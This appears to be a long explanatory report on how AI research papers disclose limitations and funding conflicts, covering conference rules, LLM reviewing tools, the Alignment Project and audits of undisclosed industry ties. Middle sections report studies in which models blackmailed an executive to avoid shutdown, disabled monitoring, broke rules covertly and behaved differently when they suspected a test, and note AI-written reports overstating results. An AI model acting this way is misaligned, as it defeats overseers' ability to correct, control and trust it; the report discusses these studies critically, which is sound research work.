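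There is little evidence so far on how well the procedure works. Four researchers tried a near-final version on papers they were preparing, and all four agreed that they felt better prepared to write about the papers' limitations. All were from the developers' institutions or were close collaborators. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the final version still needs proper testing, for example by comparing limitations sections written with and without it.

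### Why authors hold back

More than half of the participants in the study by Smith and colleagues raised the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One complained that reviewers might reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many, and so disclosed only some of those they knew about. Another usually included three or four, partly to avoid admitting too much to reviewers. A third left out limitations that could affect society because other machine-learning papers did not discuss them.

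Several participants said they had played down limits on how widely their results apply, because reviewers value results that apply widely. Advisers had told two junior researchers that they were listing too many limitations. Others ran out of space or did not know which limitations to put first. One participant's colleagues kept asking for a kind of Richter scale to rank limitations by severity. Smith and colleagues chose not to supply one, to avoid building their own biases about severity into the procedure.

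Participants also disagreed about whether authors should discuss things they had not tested. One wanted authors to state every "I don't know" explicitly. Another compared speculative warnings to unfounded health advice for pregnant women, which can worry people for decades before anyone checks it. Authors can partly satisfy both by separating what they measured from what they suspect. For example, the company with the office agent can report the 1% limit as a result, then say it suspects the agent may recognise tests and give any evidence for this.

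Smith and colleagues recruited most of their interviewees through social media and their own networks, and suspect that these volunteers were more open to discussing limitations than most researchers are. If so, researchers as a whole are probably more reluctant than the interviews suggest. Their fear of disclosing limitations may be exaggerated, at least with AI reviewers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found that deleting the stated limitations from 21 papers hardly changed their scores.

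### What conferences require

On the NeurIPS checklist, authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" to whether their paper discusses the limitations of the work. "No" means that the paper has limitations but does not discuss them, and "n/a" means that it has none. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review, but it only encourages a separate limitations section. It advises authors to state strong assumptions and what would happen if these did not hold, and to consider whether they used only a few datasets or runs. It also tells authors who fear rejection for disclosing limitations that the outcome may be worse if reviewers find one they left out.

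NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward candour, and its review form asks them whether the authors have adequately addressed the limitations and possible harms of their work. Reviewers can simply write "yes" if they think so, and should otherwise suggest improvements.

ACL Rolling Review requires a section headed "Limitations" and rejects papers without one before they reach reviewers. The ACL gave an example in the call for papers for its 2023 conference. Mentioning only that a method was tested on English is probably not enough. It is much better to say that the method works mostly for languages which, like English, have few word endings. Readers can then predict that the method may struggle with Finnish or Turkish, which have many.

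| | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | An answer to a checklist question | A section headed "Limitations" |
| Penalty for leaving it out | Rejection without review if the checklist is missing | Rejection without review |
| Does the discussion use up the page limit? | Yes, if it is in the main text | No |

A "yes" on the checklist shows only that the authors believe they have discussed some limitation somewhere. The company that wrote "more testing is needed" could honestly answer "yes", and so could one that published the whole table above. NeurIPS asks authors who answer "yes" to point to the relevant section, but not all do. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about AI's effects on people's emotional lives, answers "yes" and explains that it has no separate limitations section but discusses gaps in its list of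 harms and the lack of evidence for some of those harms. This is more helpful than a bare "yes", but a reader still has to search the paper for the discussion.

Requiring a limitations section makes it easier to find but not necessarily better. An administrator can check in seconds that the heading exists, but judging the text takes an expert. *BAGELS* (2025), a project that collects limitations from research papers, notes that authors required to discuss limitations sometimes resort to generic or irrelevant remarks.

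### How often papers acknowledge limitations

The best-known early count comes from medicine and related sciences. Ioannidis (2007), in *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature*, searched articles published in 2005 in some of the most cited journals. Only 17% of 400 articles used the words "limitation", "caveat" or "caution", according to the Embassy of Good Science's page of the same title, and only 1% used "limitation" in the abstract. None discussed how a limitation affected its conclusions. A word search misses authors who wrote "weakness" or described a problem without using any of the search terms, so 17% probably underestimates how many articles acknowledged limitations.

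Researchers who read the papers got a much higher figure. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* covers 300 biomedical publications, of which 73% acknowledged at least one limitation in the discussion section, with a median of three. Only 5% did so in the abstract. Of the 219 publications that acknowledged limitations, 84% did not moderate their conclusions to reflect them. This is the more worrying result, because a limitation that doesn't affect the conclusions does little for readers who skip the discussion. Both counts are old and from another field, so they don't show how often AI researchers acknowledge limitations today.

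Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous checklist responses from authors who had submitted papers on language processing. The checklist covered reproducibility, not limitations, but the study is useful evidence about checklists in general. Authors reported more of the requested details, such as their models' settings, after the checklist was introduced. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers meet more of the checklist's criteria, but an author who notices the pattern has a reason to answer "yes" in doubtful cases. Only 46% of submissions claimed to release their code, so many authors were evidently still willing to answer "no" to a question with a clear factual answer. A doubtful "yes" is much easier to justify when the question is whether a paper "discusses limitations".

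Nobody appears to have published a count of how often AI safety papers state their limitations, or how well. The nearest evidence comes from computer security, where Arp and colleagues found that authors had discussed only 22% of the pitfalls in the papers reviewed. For a similar count in AI safety, researchers could draw a few hundred papers at random from the 2,182 that Silva and Oduro identified and record whether each limitation comes with a claim, a direction, a size and a remedy. Counting only how many papers have a limitations section would be less useful, because that depends largely on which conferences require one.

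### Language models that look for missing limitations

Several teams have tried to give authors and reviewers automatic help. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which authors could have a language model check their checklist answers before the deadline. Authors volunteered 234 papers. Over 70% of those who answered a survey afterwards found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20 of 52 responses) or too strict (14 of 52).

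Goldberg and colleagues also showed that authors could improve the assistant's verdict by inventing justifications for their answers. So a model that checks whether an explanation sounds adequate has some of the same weakness as a checkbox. The authors in the trial were volunteers, so it shows little about people who would rather not discuss the limitations of their work.

Xu and colleagues tested whether models could find limitations planted in research papers. They altered passages in 500 papers on language processing, for example by removing a comparison with an established method, to produce 1,000 test examples. The researchers told each system which aspect of the paper to examine and allowed it three guesses. Human graders judged that GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, found the planted limitation 46% of the time, or 62% when it could consult related papers. People found it 82%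 of the time. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the gap may well have narrowed or closed.

Finding limitations that real authors left out seems harder. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system of five AI critics, each with a speciality such as methods or fairness, that must defend their objections against an AI advocate for the paper. The researchers collected 1,905 limitations that reviewers or later papers had pointed out but the original authors had not acknowledged. On 100 papers, the system's first ten objections covered 36% of the listed limitations, and 40% of its objections matched one on the list. A single simple prompt covered 19%, and 14% of its objections matched.

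The researchers note that their list is incomplete and conclude that both of the system's scores are lower bounds. This is correct for the 40%, because some objections that matched nothing on the list may have been valid. But the 36% could be too high, because the system may also have missed the unlisted limitations, which would lower its share of all the limitations in those papers. The researchers also found that 42% of the listed limitations that every method missed required knowledge of later work, so it would be unfair to blame the original authors for leaving those out.

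AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports what 45 scientists thought of AI reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals. In 37 of their 260 comments on weaknesses in the reviews, the scientists said that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. In another 100, they objected to criticism that ignored the norms of the field or made excessive demands. An author who follows such advice may list so many trivial limitations that the important one is hard to find.

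Readers benefit from seeing where each suggested limitation came from. The system in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) labels every limitation as stated by the authors, inferred by the model, derived from a reviewer's perspective or taken from cited work. An author can then focus on checking the inferred ones. Models are probably more useful for critiquing a limitations section than for writing one, since Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2026 that AI-written reports on the models' own experiments overstated the results.

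### Blackmail in a simulated company

Limitations stated in a paper do not always reach the public. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues, working with Anthropic, placed 16 AI models from several developers in simulated companies and gave them access to email. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable public model, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

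Lynch and colleagues, who tested whether AI models would resort to blackmail and other harmful acts, said they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. They acknowledged that they had deliberately left the models few options besides failing at their goal or doing harm, whereas real situations usually offer more. They had also put the important facts close together, which they said may have made blackmail look like the expected next move.

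The headlines left out much of this. The technology news site VentureBeat put the 96% figure in its headline, and TechCrunch announced that most AI models will resort to blackmail. TechCrunch's article did mention Anthropic's view that blackmail is uncommon in today's models, but someone who read only the headline would have mistaken behaviour in a contrived scenario for a general tendency.

The lack of harmless options probably raised the blackmail rate, while the models' ability to recognise a test may have lowered it. In a variant with instructions to consider whether the scenario was a test, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was not. This is only a correlation, because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion, and some other difference between them might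 explain the gap. Still, nobody can convert the 96% into a rate for real companies. An experiment in which the model could also appeal to another manager would at least show how much the lack of harmless options mattered.

### The dispute over evidence of scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers often relied on striking anecdotes and read human abilities into the animals' behaviour. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that many of its signs followed prompts from its teachers.

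Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in some research on scheming, which they criticise for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and clear theory, and using words that imply human motives. For example, researchers might tell an agent to reach its goal at all costs and then find that it switches off a monitoring program. Without runs that leave out the instruction, a reader cannot tell whether the agent was pursuing a goal of its own or doing what it thought the researchers had asked. A limitations statement should mention the missing comparison, but running it would be better.

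A single well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, and waiting for a complete theory could delay work on a serious danger. These points answer part of the criticism, but claims about how often models scheme, or why, do need controls.

Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, published their study two months later and avoided several of these weaknesses. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in more than 180 test environments. Special training reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. They had found that a model's awareness of being tested reduces covert actions, so they warned that this awareness might explain part of the drop. The improvement in real use may therefore be smaller than the one they measured.

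### Listing what a study does not show

Authors can also anticipate misreadings and reject them one by one, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did when it published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* in 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

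The result was easy to exaggerate, so METR's announcement included a list of claims for which the study gave no evidence, with a reason for each:

| What the study does not show | METR's reason |
|---|---|
| AI fails to speed up many or most software developers | The programmers and projects may not represent most software work |
| AI fails to speed up people in other kinds of work | The study covered only software development |
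| Future AI will fail to speed up programmers in the same setting | Progress is hard to predict and had been fast |
| No better way of using the existing tools would help | Better prompting or training on the particular project might give a speed-up |

Each entry names a conclusion that a hurried reader might draw, which makes the list harder to misunderstand than a general warning about sample size. The list also made the study easier to use after the tools changed, because nobody could fairly cite its early-2025 result as evidence against later models. It does not give the size of any effect, so it works best alongside a fuller limitations section. The company with the office agent could add a similar three-line list to its report, stating that its 300 runs do not show that the agent is safe in a million uses, in tasks unlike the 30 tested, or when the agent does not suspect a test.

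## Funding and competing-interest statements

A limitations section covers the weaknesses that authors can see in their own study. Money and loyalty can also weaken a study, sometimes without the authors noticing. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) points out that people with a conflict of interest do not necessarily act on it. For example, a researcher who tests her own employer's filter has a conflict of interest even if she reports every failure.

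### What NeurIPS requires

NeurIPS asks the authors of accepted papers about two kinds of money, in each case over the 36 months before they submitted the paper.

A funding statement lists any outside support that helped the researchers do the work. This includes grants and stipends, as well as staff, data labelling, hardware, cloud services and help with programming. A team that received no money but ran its experiments on donated chips would therefore declare the chips.

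Under competing interests, authors list other financial relationships that people might think influenced the paper. The other party only has to be broadly relevant to the paper, and the amount does not matter. NeurIPS's examples include a sabbatical at a company, a part-time job, a lecture fee, a seat on a startup's advisory board and travel support. Money promised but not yet paid also counts. Authors do not have to repeat their primary affiliation.

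A university researcher who tests a chatbot using a government grant and free cloud computing lists both as funding. If she gave a paid lecture at the chatbot's developer two years earlier, she lists the fee as a competing interest. She can leave out her university, and she could also leave out the fee if she had given the lecture four years earlier.

NeurIPS does not ask for funding amounts or for the funder's role in designing and reporting the study. CONSORT requires medical trials to report that role. The NeurIPS rule had nearly the same wording in 2020.

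Authors add this information only after acceptance, according to NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*. Anonymous review is meant to stop reviewers from favouring a friend or a famous laboratory, and a grant number could identify the authors. Reviewers therefore cannot tell whether a filter's maker paid for the test. By the time the authors write their statement, the reviewers have finished and cannot question a gap in it.

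### Rules at other venues

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has a partial solution. Its 2026 rules, *Peer-review Ethics*, require authors to disclose financial and other substantive conflicts when they submit, but only the program chairs and an integrity chair can see the disclosures. ICML gives the example of industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's own product. If the chairs think reviewers need to know about a conflict, they may share limited details without identifying the authors. If a paper is accepted, its authors then add a brief public statement. The 2025 rules, *Publication Ethics*, also required disclosure to the chairs but had no procedure for telling reviewers.

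ICLR requires much less. Its 2027 guidelines require a statement on AI use, but only suggest conflicts of interest and sponsorship as topics for an optional ethics statement. The ICLR code of ethics tells researchers to report any possible conflicts, including those from funding, but it describes itself as a set of principles and not as prescriptive. Naming a sponsor in a submission may also reveal who wrote it, and ICLR rejects without review any paper that identifies its authors.

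*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires authors to disclose conflicts of interest confidentially when they submit to language processing conferences. Authors may name their funding sources in the acknowledgements, but the policy's section on conflicts does not require a public statement.

Medical journals handle disclosure more thoroughly. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, has a standard disclosure form with a separate line for stock and stock options. DergiPark's *Conflicts of Interest*, a small journal's page restating the committee's rules, makes authors responsible for disclosing all financial and personal relationships that might bias their work or appear to.

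Neither arXiv nor the Alignment Forum appears to require a funding statement, so readers depend on what the authors volunteer. The first versions of the preprint on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems for testing AI, did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work.

| Venue | What authors tell the organisers | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Nothing about funding until acceptance | Funding and competing interests over 36 months |
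| ICML 2026 | Conflicts, at submission | A brief statement of relevant conflicts and financial support |
| ICLR 2027 | Possible conflicts, under a general duty in the code of ethics | An ethics statement, if the authors write one |
| ACL | Conflicts, in confidence, at submission | Funding sources, if the authors acknowledge them |
| Leading medical journals | Financial and personal relationships, on a standard form | A disclosure statement with the article |
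| arXiv and the Alignment Forum | Apparently nothing | Whatever the authors volunteer |

### Declarations used to assign reviewers

Conferences also use declarations of conflicts to keep papers away from reviewers who are close to the authors. NeurIPS authors and reviewers list all their jobs from the last three years, including consulting for one day a week, in a profile on the website OpenReview. They also list relatives, doctoral supervisors and students, and recent co-authors. ICML has a similar system. ACL Rolling Review's *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest* (2022) gives the ACL's definition, which covers supervisors, students and collaborators from the previous five years, people at the same company or institution, and anyone with another reason for bias.

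Readers of the finished paper learn little from these declarations. The job history on OpenReview is public, so a determined reader could discover that an author used to work for a developer, but it does not include grants or shares. The declarations also mostly identify reviewers' conflicts with authors, not with the paper's subject. If university researchers attack a company's chatbot, the automatic check may not flag a reviewer from that company, because the reviewer shares no employer with them.

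### Jobs, shares and other hard cases

NeurIPS does not require a developer's staff to list the company as a competing interest when they study its own model, because it is their primary affiliation. The company is probably not a "third party" either, so they could write "none" under both funding and competing interests. Readers therefore have to check the affiliations as well as the statement. Authors do have to list a part-time job at the developer, or a full-time job there that they left two years ago. The wording leaves open whether the employer could change the paper or stop its publication.

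NeurIPS's guidance is less clear about shares and options. They are financial relationships, so the general wording covers them, but none of the examples mentions them, and the final instruction is to list "all sources of revenue paid or promised to be paid". An unsold share may have paid nothing, with no promise that it will, so honest authors could reasonably disagree about whether to list it. Employees with shares in their own company could also argue that the exemption for primary affiliations covers those shares. This gap is serious because shares can give an author more to lose than a salary does. A researcher with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if a damaging result lowers the price by 5%, while her salary stays the same.

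Free model access counts as support if the authors used it for the paper. A researcher who pays the normal price has nothing to declare. The entry would be the same for $50 of credit as for $500,000, and NeurIPS does not ask about conditions, such as a right for the developer to read the draft. Early access to an unreleased model has no list price, but it may be worth more to a researcher than money because few others can do the same study. The developer can also refuse such access next time.

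A fellowship from a developer is funding if it supported the paper, much like the company scholarship in one of NeurIPS's examples, and a competing interest if it supported an earlier project within the 36 months. When a charity runs the fellowship with a developer's money, the author can name only the charity and still answer the question as most people would read it, so the reader never learns about the developer.

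An author's grant may come from a foundation whose main donor owns shares in the developer under study. NeurIPS asks about authors' financial relationships but not their funders', so the author can name the foundation without mentioning the shares. (The same question arises with donors to evaluators such as METR.) The author may not know about the shares, and it would be unreasonable to expect a doctoral student to investigate a donor's investments, but authors could still mention holdings that the donor or foundation has made public. Readers should not assume they know which way such a tie would bias the research, because a donor may profit from good news about the company and still want researchers to find its faults.

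Expected employment is the hardest case to define. A signed job offer counts as promised revenue, so the NeurIPS rule covers it if it came before submission. Read literally, the 36-month window excludes an offer that arrives between submission and the final version, even though the author may still be revising the text. The rule doesn't cover interviews or hopes of a job. The publication policy of ACM, a society for computing professionals, goes further and counts working relationships that a person reasonably expects within the next year. Disclosures from every student who might one day apply to OpenAI would tell readers very little. It might be better to require disclosure of any application, interview or offer that occurs during the work.

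NeurIPS also limits its question to money, so an author whose husband works for the developer may have nothing to declare, although many readers would want to know. In 2022, FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, used broader wording that covered any financial interest in an entity that the paper's publication may affect. It gave patent applications as an example and told authors to disclose if they were unsure.

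### Pooled funds and the Alignment Project

A pooled fund collects money from several backers and gives it out under one name. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, is a large example. It started with over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that more backers had brought the total to over £27 million (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The institute now lists 16 backers, including four technology companies, government bodies, charities and investors.

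The fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and made 60 grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant was around £450,000. The institute's *The Alignment Project* says the fund can also offer computing time and credit for using AI models, both forms of in-kind support.

OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the existing selection process and only allows the fund to support more projects that have already passed it. The timing makes this plausible, since full applications were due in October 2025 and the institute had planned to decide by mid-November, three months before OpenAI announced its grant.

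However, the rules allowed other companies to influence the selection. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* provided for an assessment panel independent of the staff who helped applicants with their proposals, but it also let each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already funders at that point, but the guidance is not evidence that either company influenced any decisions.

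Funders can also influence a project after choosing it. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that any publication restrictions would depend on the project and its funding source. The institute normally pays grants monthly in arrears, and only if the researchers report on their milestones. For-profit applicants may instead receive venture capital, which gives an investor a share of the company doing the research.

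Advisers can have ties to a fund's grantees too. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is on the fund's advisory board. The UK AI Security Institute describes the advisers' role as guiding the fund's direction and research focus, not choosing grants. It also told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. Mentioning the connection in LawZero's papers would still be prudent.

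The NeurIPS wording requires a grantee to list the Alignment Project, any free computing time, and any company that the funding agreement names as the funder. It is unclear from the wording whether a grantee must name the backers when the agreement is with the institute alone. A reader who saw only "UK AI Security Institute" on a paper about an OpenAI model would probably assume that taxpayers had paid for everything. Listing all 16 backers every time would make the important one hard to notice, so authors could name the fund and then any backer with a stake in the result. For a paper on the economics of incentives that tests no company's product, naming the fund may be enough.

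### A model statement

Three researchers decide to test the hypothetical filter in French. The filter's maker, here called Halden AI, gives them access to it and also provides one of the authors. All names and amounts are invented.

> The Orrin Foundation paid M.T.'s salary and the graders' wages ($85,000). Halden AI, which makes the filter, gave us free access worth about $12,000 at its normal prices. J.L. received $40,000 from the Northern Safety Fund. Halden AI supplies about a fifth of that fund's money and had no part in choosing this project. Halden AI suggested testing the filter in French. R.O., a Halden AI employee who holds options on its shares, set up the access and described the filter in the paper, but did not choose the 400 requests or grade the answers. Nobody else at Halden AI saw the results before we submitted the paper. Our agreement gave the company 14 days to ask us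 to remove dangerous details from the final version. It asked us to remove two requests, and we did. No funder could change our conclusions or prevent publication. M.T. was a paid intern at Halden AI in 2025 and has accepted a job that starts in January 2027. The founder of the Orrin Foundation has said publicly that she owns shares in Halden AI. J.L. has received no other money from AI developers in the past 36 months and owns no shares in them.

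NeurIPS would require the authors to list the foundation, the fund, the free access and M.T.'s internship, as well as the job if M.T. accepted it before submission. It would not require the amounts, the paragraph on the role of funders or the founder's shares, and its wording leaves unclear whether R.O.'s options must be listed. The paragraph on roles is probably the most useful, because it identifies the parts of the study that Halden AI could have influenced. Readers learn from it that R.O. did not choose the requests, and that testing French and not Finnish was the company's idea. They may suspect that Halden AI already knew the filter worked well in French.

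### Disclosing a conflict or removing it

Conferences handle reviewers' conflicts of interest by reassigning papers rather than disclosing the conflicts. If a professor would otherwise review her former student's paper, NeurIPS gives it to someone else, which is easy because it has thousands of reviewers.

Authors are much harder to replace. OpenAI argues that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. The company benefits from this argument, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without its developer's help. Refusing company money would also mean less funding for research. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the Alignment Project would have had enough money for about 12 fewer grants of average size. Disclosure takes authors an hour or so and lets the research go ahead.

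A competing-interest statement leaves readers to work out how much to discount a result. Readers who learn that the filter's maker paid for the test cannot tell whether to treat 98% as 97% or as 70%, and may discount it too much or not at all. The statement also does not make the test any fairer if the company picked 50 easy requests.

A team can often remove part of the conflict. Only Halden AI can give access to its unreleased filter, but anyone who knows French can write the requests, and graders with no stake in the company can judge the answers. The contract can guarantee publication whatever the result. An author can sell their shares, or leave decisions about the data to colleagues who own none. A pooled fund also helps if the companies that pay into it cannot choose the projects or approve the papers. Authors should take steps like these where they are easy, and disclose any remaining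 conflicts.

### Should the funder matter at all?

Some researchers would object, with good reason, that the quality of evidence does not depend on who paid for it. A computer-checked proof is correct no matter who funded it, and pointing to a funder does not identify a mistake. Anonymous review rests on much the same idea. Treating every declared tie as proof of bias also discourages honest authors from declaring any. FAccT told its authors that a disclosure "does not indicate a bias" but shows a commitment to transparency.

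Readers of an experiment do not see all the evidence. The authors choose which requests to send, when to stop and which results to report, and a funder may control what they can publish.

Suppose a company advertises that its filter stops 98% of harmful requests, when the true rate is 95%, and pays five teams to test it honestly with 50 requests each. Each team has about a 28% chance of seeing the filter stop at least 49 of the 50, and the chance that at least one team sees this is about 81%. If the company's contracts let it decide who may publish, it can release the best result and keep the other four private. The published paper could have sound methods, open data and no errors and still give the wrong impression. A reader who knows that the company paid for the test has a reason to ask how many others it commissioned.

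## Studies and cases of undisclosed funding

An author who writes "none" under competing interests may have no ties or may have left some out. Researchers check by comparing the statement with other records, such as funders' grant lists, the author's CV and employment history, and the acknowledgements in the author's earlier papers. If a company's list of fellowships includes an author who declared nothing, and the fellowship falls within the period the venue asks about, the researchers count the fellowship as a missing disclosure.

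Studies of company ties are easy to misquote because people often merge three claims: that ties are common, that authors fail to disclose them, and that ties change results. A study can show that ties are common without showing whether authors disclose them or whether they affect results.

### How researchers find missing disclosures

If the three authors who tested Halden AI's filter in French had published no disclosure statement, an auditor would find some of their ties within minutes but might never find others.

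| Tie | Where an auditor could find it |
|---|---|
| M.T.'s internship in 2025 | M.T.'s CV |
| M.T.'s next job | Nowhere until M.T. starts work in January 2027 |
| J.L.'s $40,000 grant | The Northern Safety Fund's list of grants |
| Halden AI's share of that fund's money | The fund's list of donors, if it publishes one |
| Free access to the filter | Probably nowhere |
| R.O.'s share options | Probably nowhere, although the paper would give R.O.'s employer |

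The most thorough recent audit is from a nearby field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for the years in which each of the 1,210 authors had worked for, received money from or collaborated with employees of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Their sources were OpenAlex, an open index of academic papers, and the companies' own announcements of grants and fellowships. They then applied each publisher's time limit for disclosure, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. An undisclosed grant from four and a half years earlier would therefore count as a missing disclosure in *Science* but not in *Nature*.

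This method misses many financial ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also read the CVs of journal editors, and found that public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If the same rate holds for authors and each year is detected independently, the method has a 36% chance of identifying an author with three funded years. It also misses shares, consulting, board seats and unrestricted gifts.

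An auditor can also wrongly accuse people of failing to disclose funding. The Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc*, a 2017 report by a campaign group, listed 329 papers on public policy that Google had "in some way funded", and found no disclosure in 66% of them. Three days later the group published corrections in the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*. It had overlooked disclosures in two papers, counted a 2014 fellowship against a paper from 2011, and included a scholar whose post at a Google-funded centre was unpaid. An academic at a Georgetown University centre also complained that the list had left him out, which alerted the group to a funding tie it had missed. Neither Google nor the centre appeared to have made that funding public.

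Other disputes were about definitions. In *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, Google objected that the group had counted work backed by any organisation that Google had ever joined or given money to. The group replied that a company could otherwise avoid disclosure by paying the university instead of the professor. Both arguments are reasonable, so a percentage of "undisclosed" papers means little without the rule for what counts as undisclosed funding. According to Fortune (2017), Google also complained that the group had not disclosed its own corporate backers, who included Google's rival Oracle.

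The campaign group made these corrections quickly because it had published its list, so the people on it could object. Bak-Coleman and colleagues kept their data private because they could not anonymize it. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a second source, but outsiders cannot look up an author to check for mistakes.

Some studies take less work because they search only the papers themselves. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) used a program to search acknowledgements for company names. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) took funders' names from Scopus, a commercial index that gets them mainly from acknowledgements. Neither method can detect undisclosed funding, so a paper that hides a company grant is counted as having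 no company funding.

### How common company ties are

In an influential early study, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) read the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and recorded whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had. They could not tell for another 118, so the true share for the four departments could be anywhere from 29%, if none of those 118 had received company money, to 73%, if all of them had.

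The share rose to 84% when Abdalla and Abdalla added past jobs at the companies and company funding for graduate study. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 32 of the 33 whose funding was known had such ties, and another 16 were unknown. These figures cover whole careers, so a professor who won a Google award in 2005 counts, although no conference would expect her to declare it in 2020. The study also does not show whether professors concealed their ties, because most of the evidence came from what they had published about themselves. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that four elite departments do not represent all academics.

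Later studies used narrower definitions and mostly got lower figures:

| Study | Sample | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 149 professors with known funding | A company grant or award at any time | 52% |
| *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* | 58,687 papers on language processing | An author with a company affiliation | 28% |
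| Hagendorff and Meding | Purely academic papers at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, 2015–2019 | A company's name in the acknowledgements | 15–20% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 papers at ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | A company among the acknowledged funders | 10% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 papers on social media | An author with recent company money, employment or collaboration | 49% |

The 28% figure covers conflicts that readers can already see, since papers print the affiliation under the author's name. The 10% figure is a minimum and excludes NeurIPS, which was not in the database.

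The 49% figure for social media is high partly because a paper counts if even one author has a tie. Only 21% of individual authors had one, but if ties were spread at random, a paper with four authors would have a 61% chance of including at least one author with a tie. The ties were instead concentrated in a small group. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and those who had published six or more of the papers almost always had a tie.

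Gnewuch and Ruas also found that company-funded papers were cited more, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. They report that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none, but this comparison is unreliable. They appear to have divided each group's h5-index (the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations) by its number of papers. The h5-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours small groups, and the company-funded group was by far the smallest.

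Comparing medians is fairer, but it does not show that the funding caused the citations. Companies may fund researchers who are already well known, or pay for software and datasets that many people then cite. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

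### How often authors leave ties out

Bak-Coleman and colleagues have the best evidence on undisclosed funding. Of the social media papers they studied, 49% had a company tie, but only 20% revealed one anywhere in the text, including in the authors' affiliations. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules. The researchers found no clear sign that disclosure was improving.

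Some of these authors may have acted in good faith. The most common tie was a past collaboration, and a professor who once wrote a paper with someone at Microsoft might not consider that a competing interest in a study of Twitter. But such misunderstandings probably don't explain most of the gap, because authors left out funding and employment about as often as collaborations.

Among the papers with an academic editor, about a third had an editor with a recent company tie, and none of the published papers mentioned the tie. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that about 80% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. This figure is less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who had agreed to be named. Editors and reviewers may also have disclosed their ties to the journals privately.

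Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclosed their own competing interests more thoroughly than all but a few authors in their sample. They reported a paid talk at Amazon, conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta, and Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of them belong.

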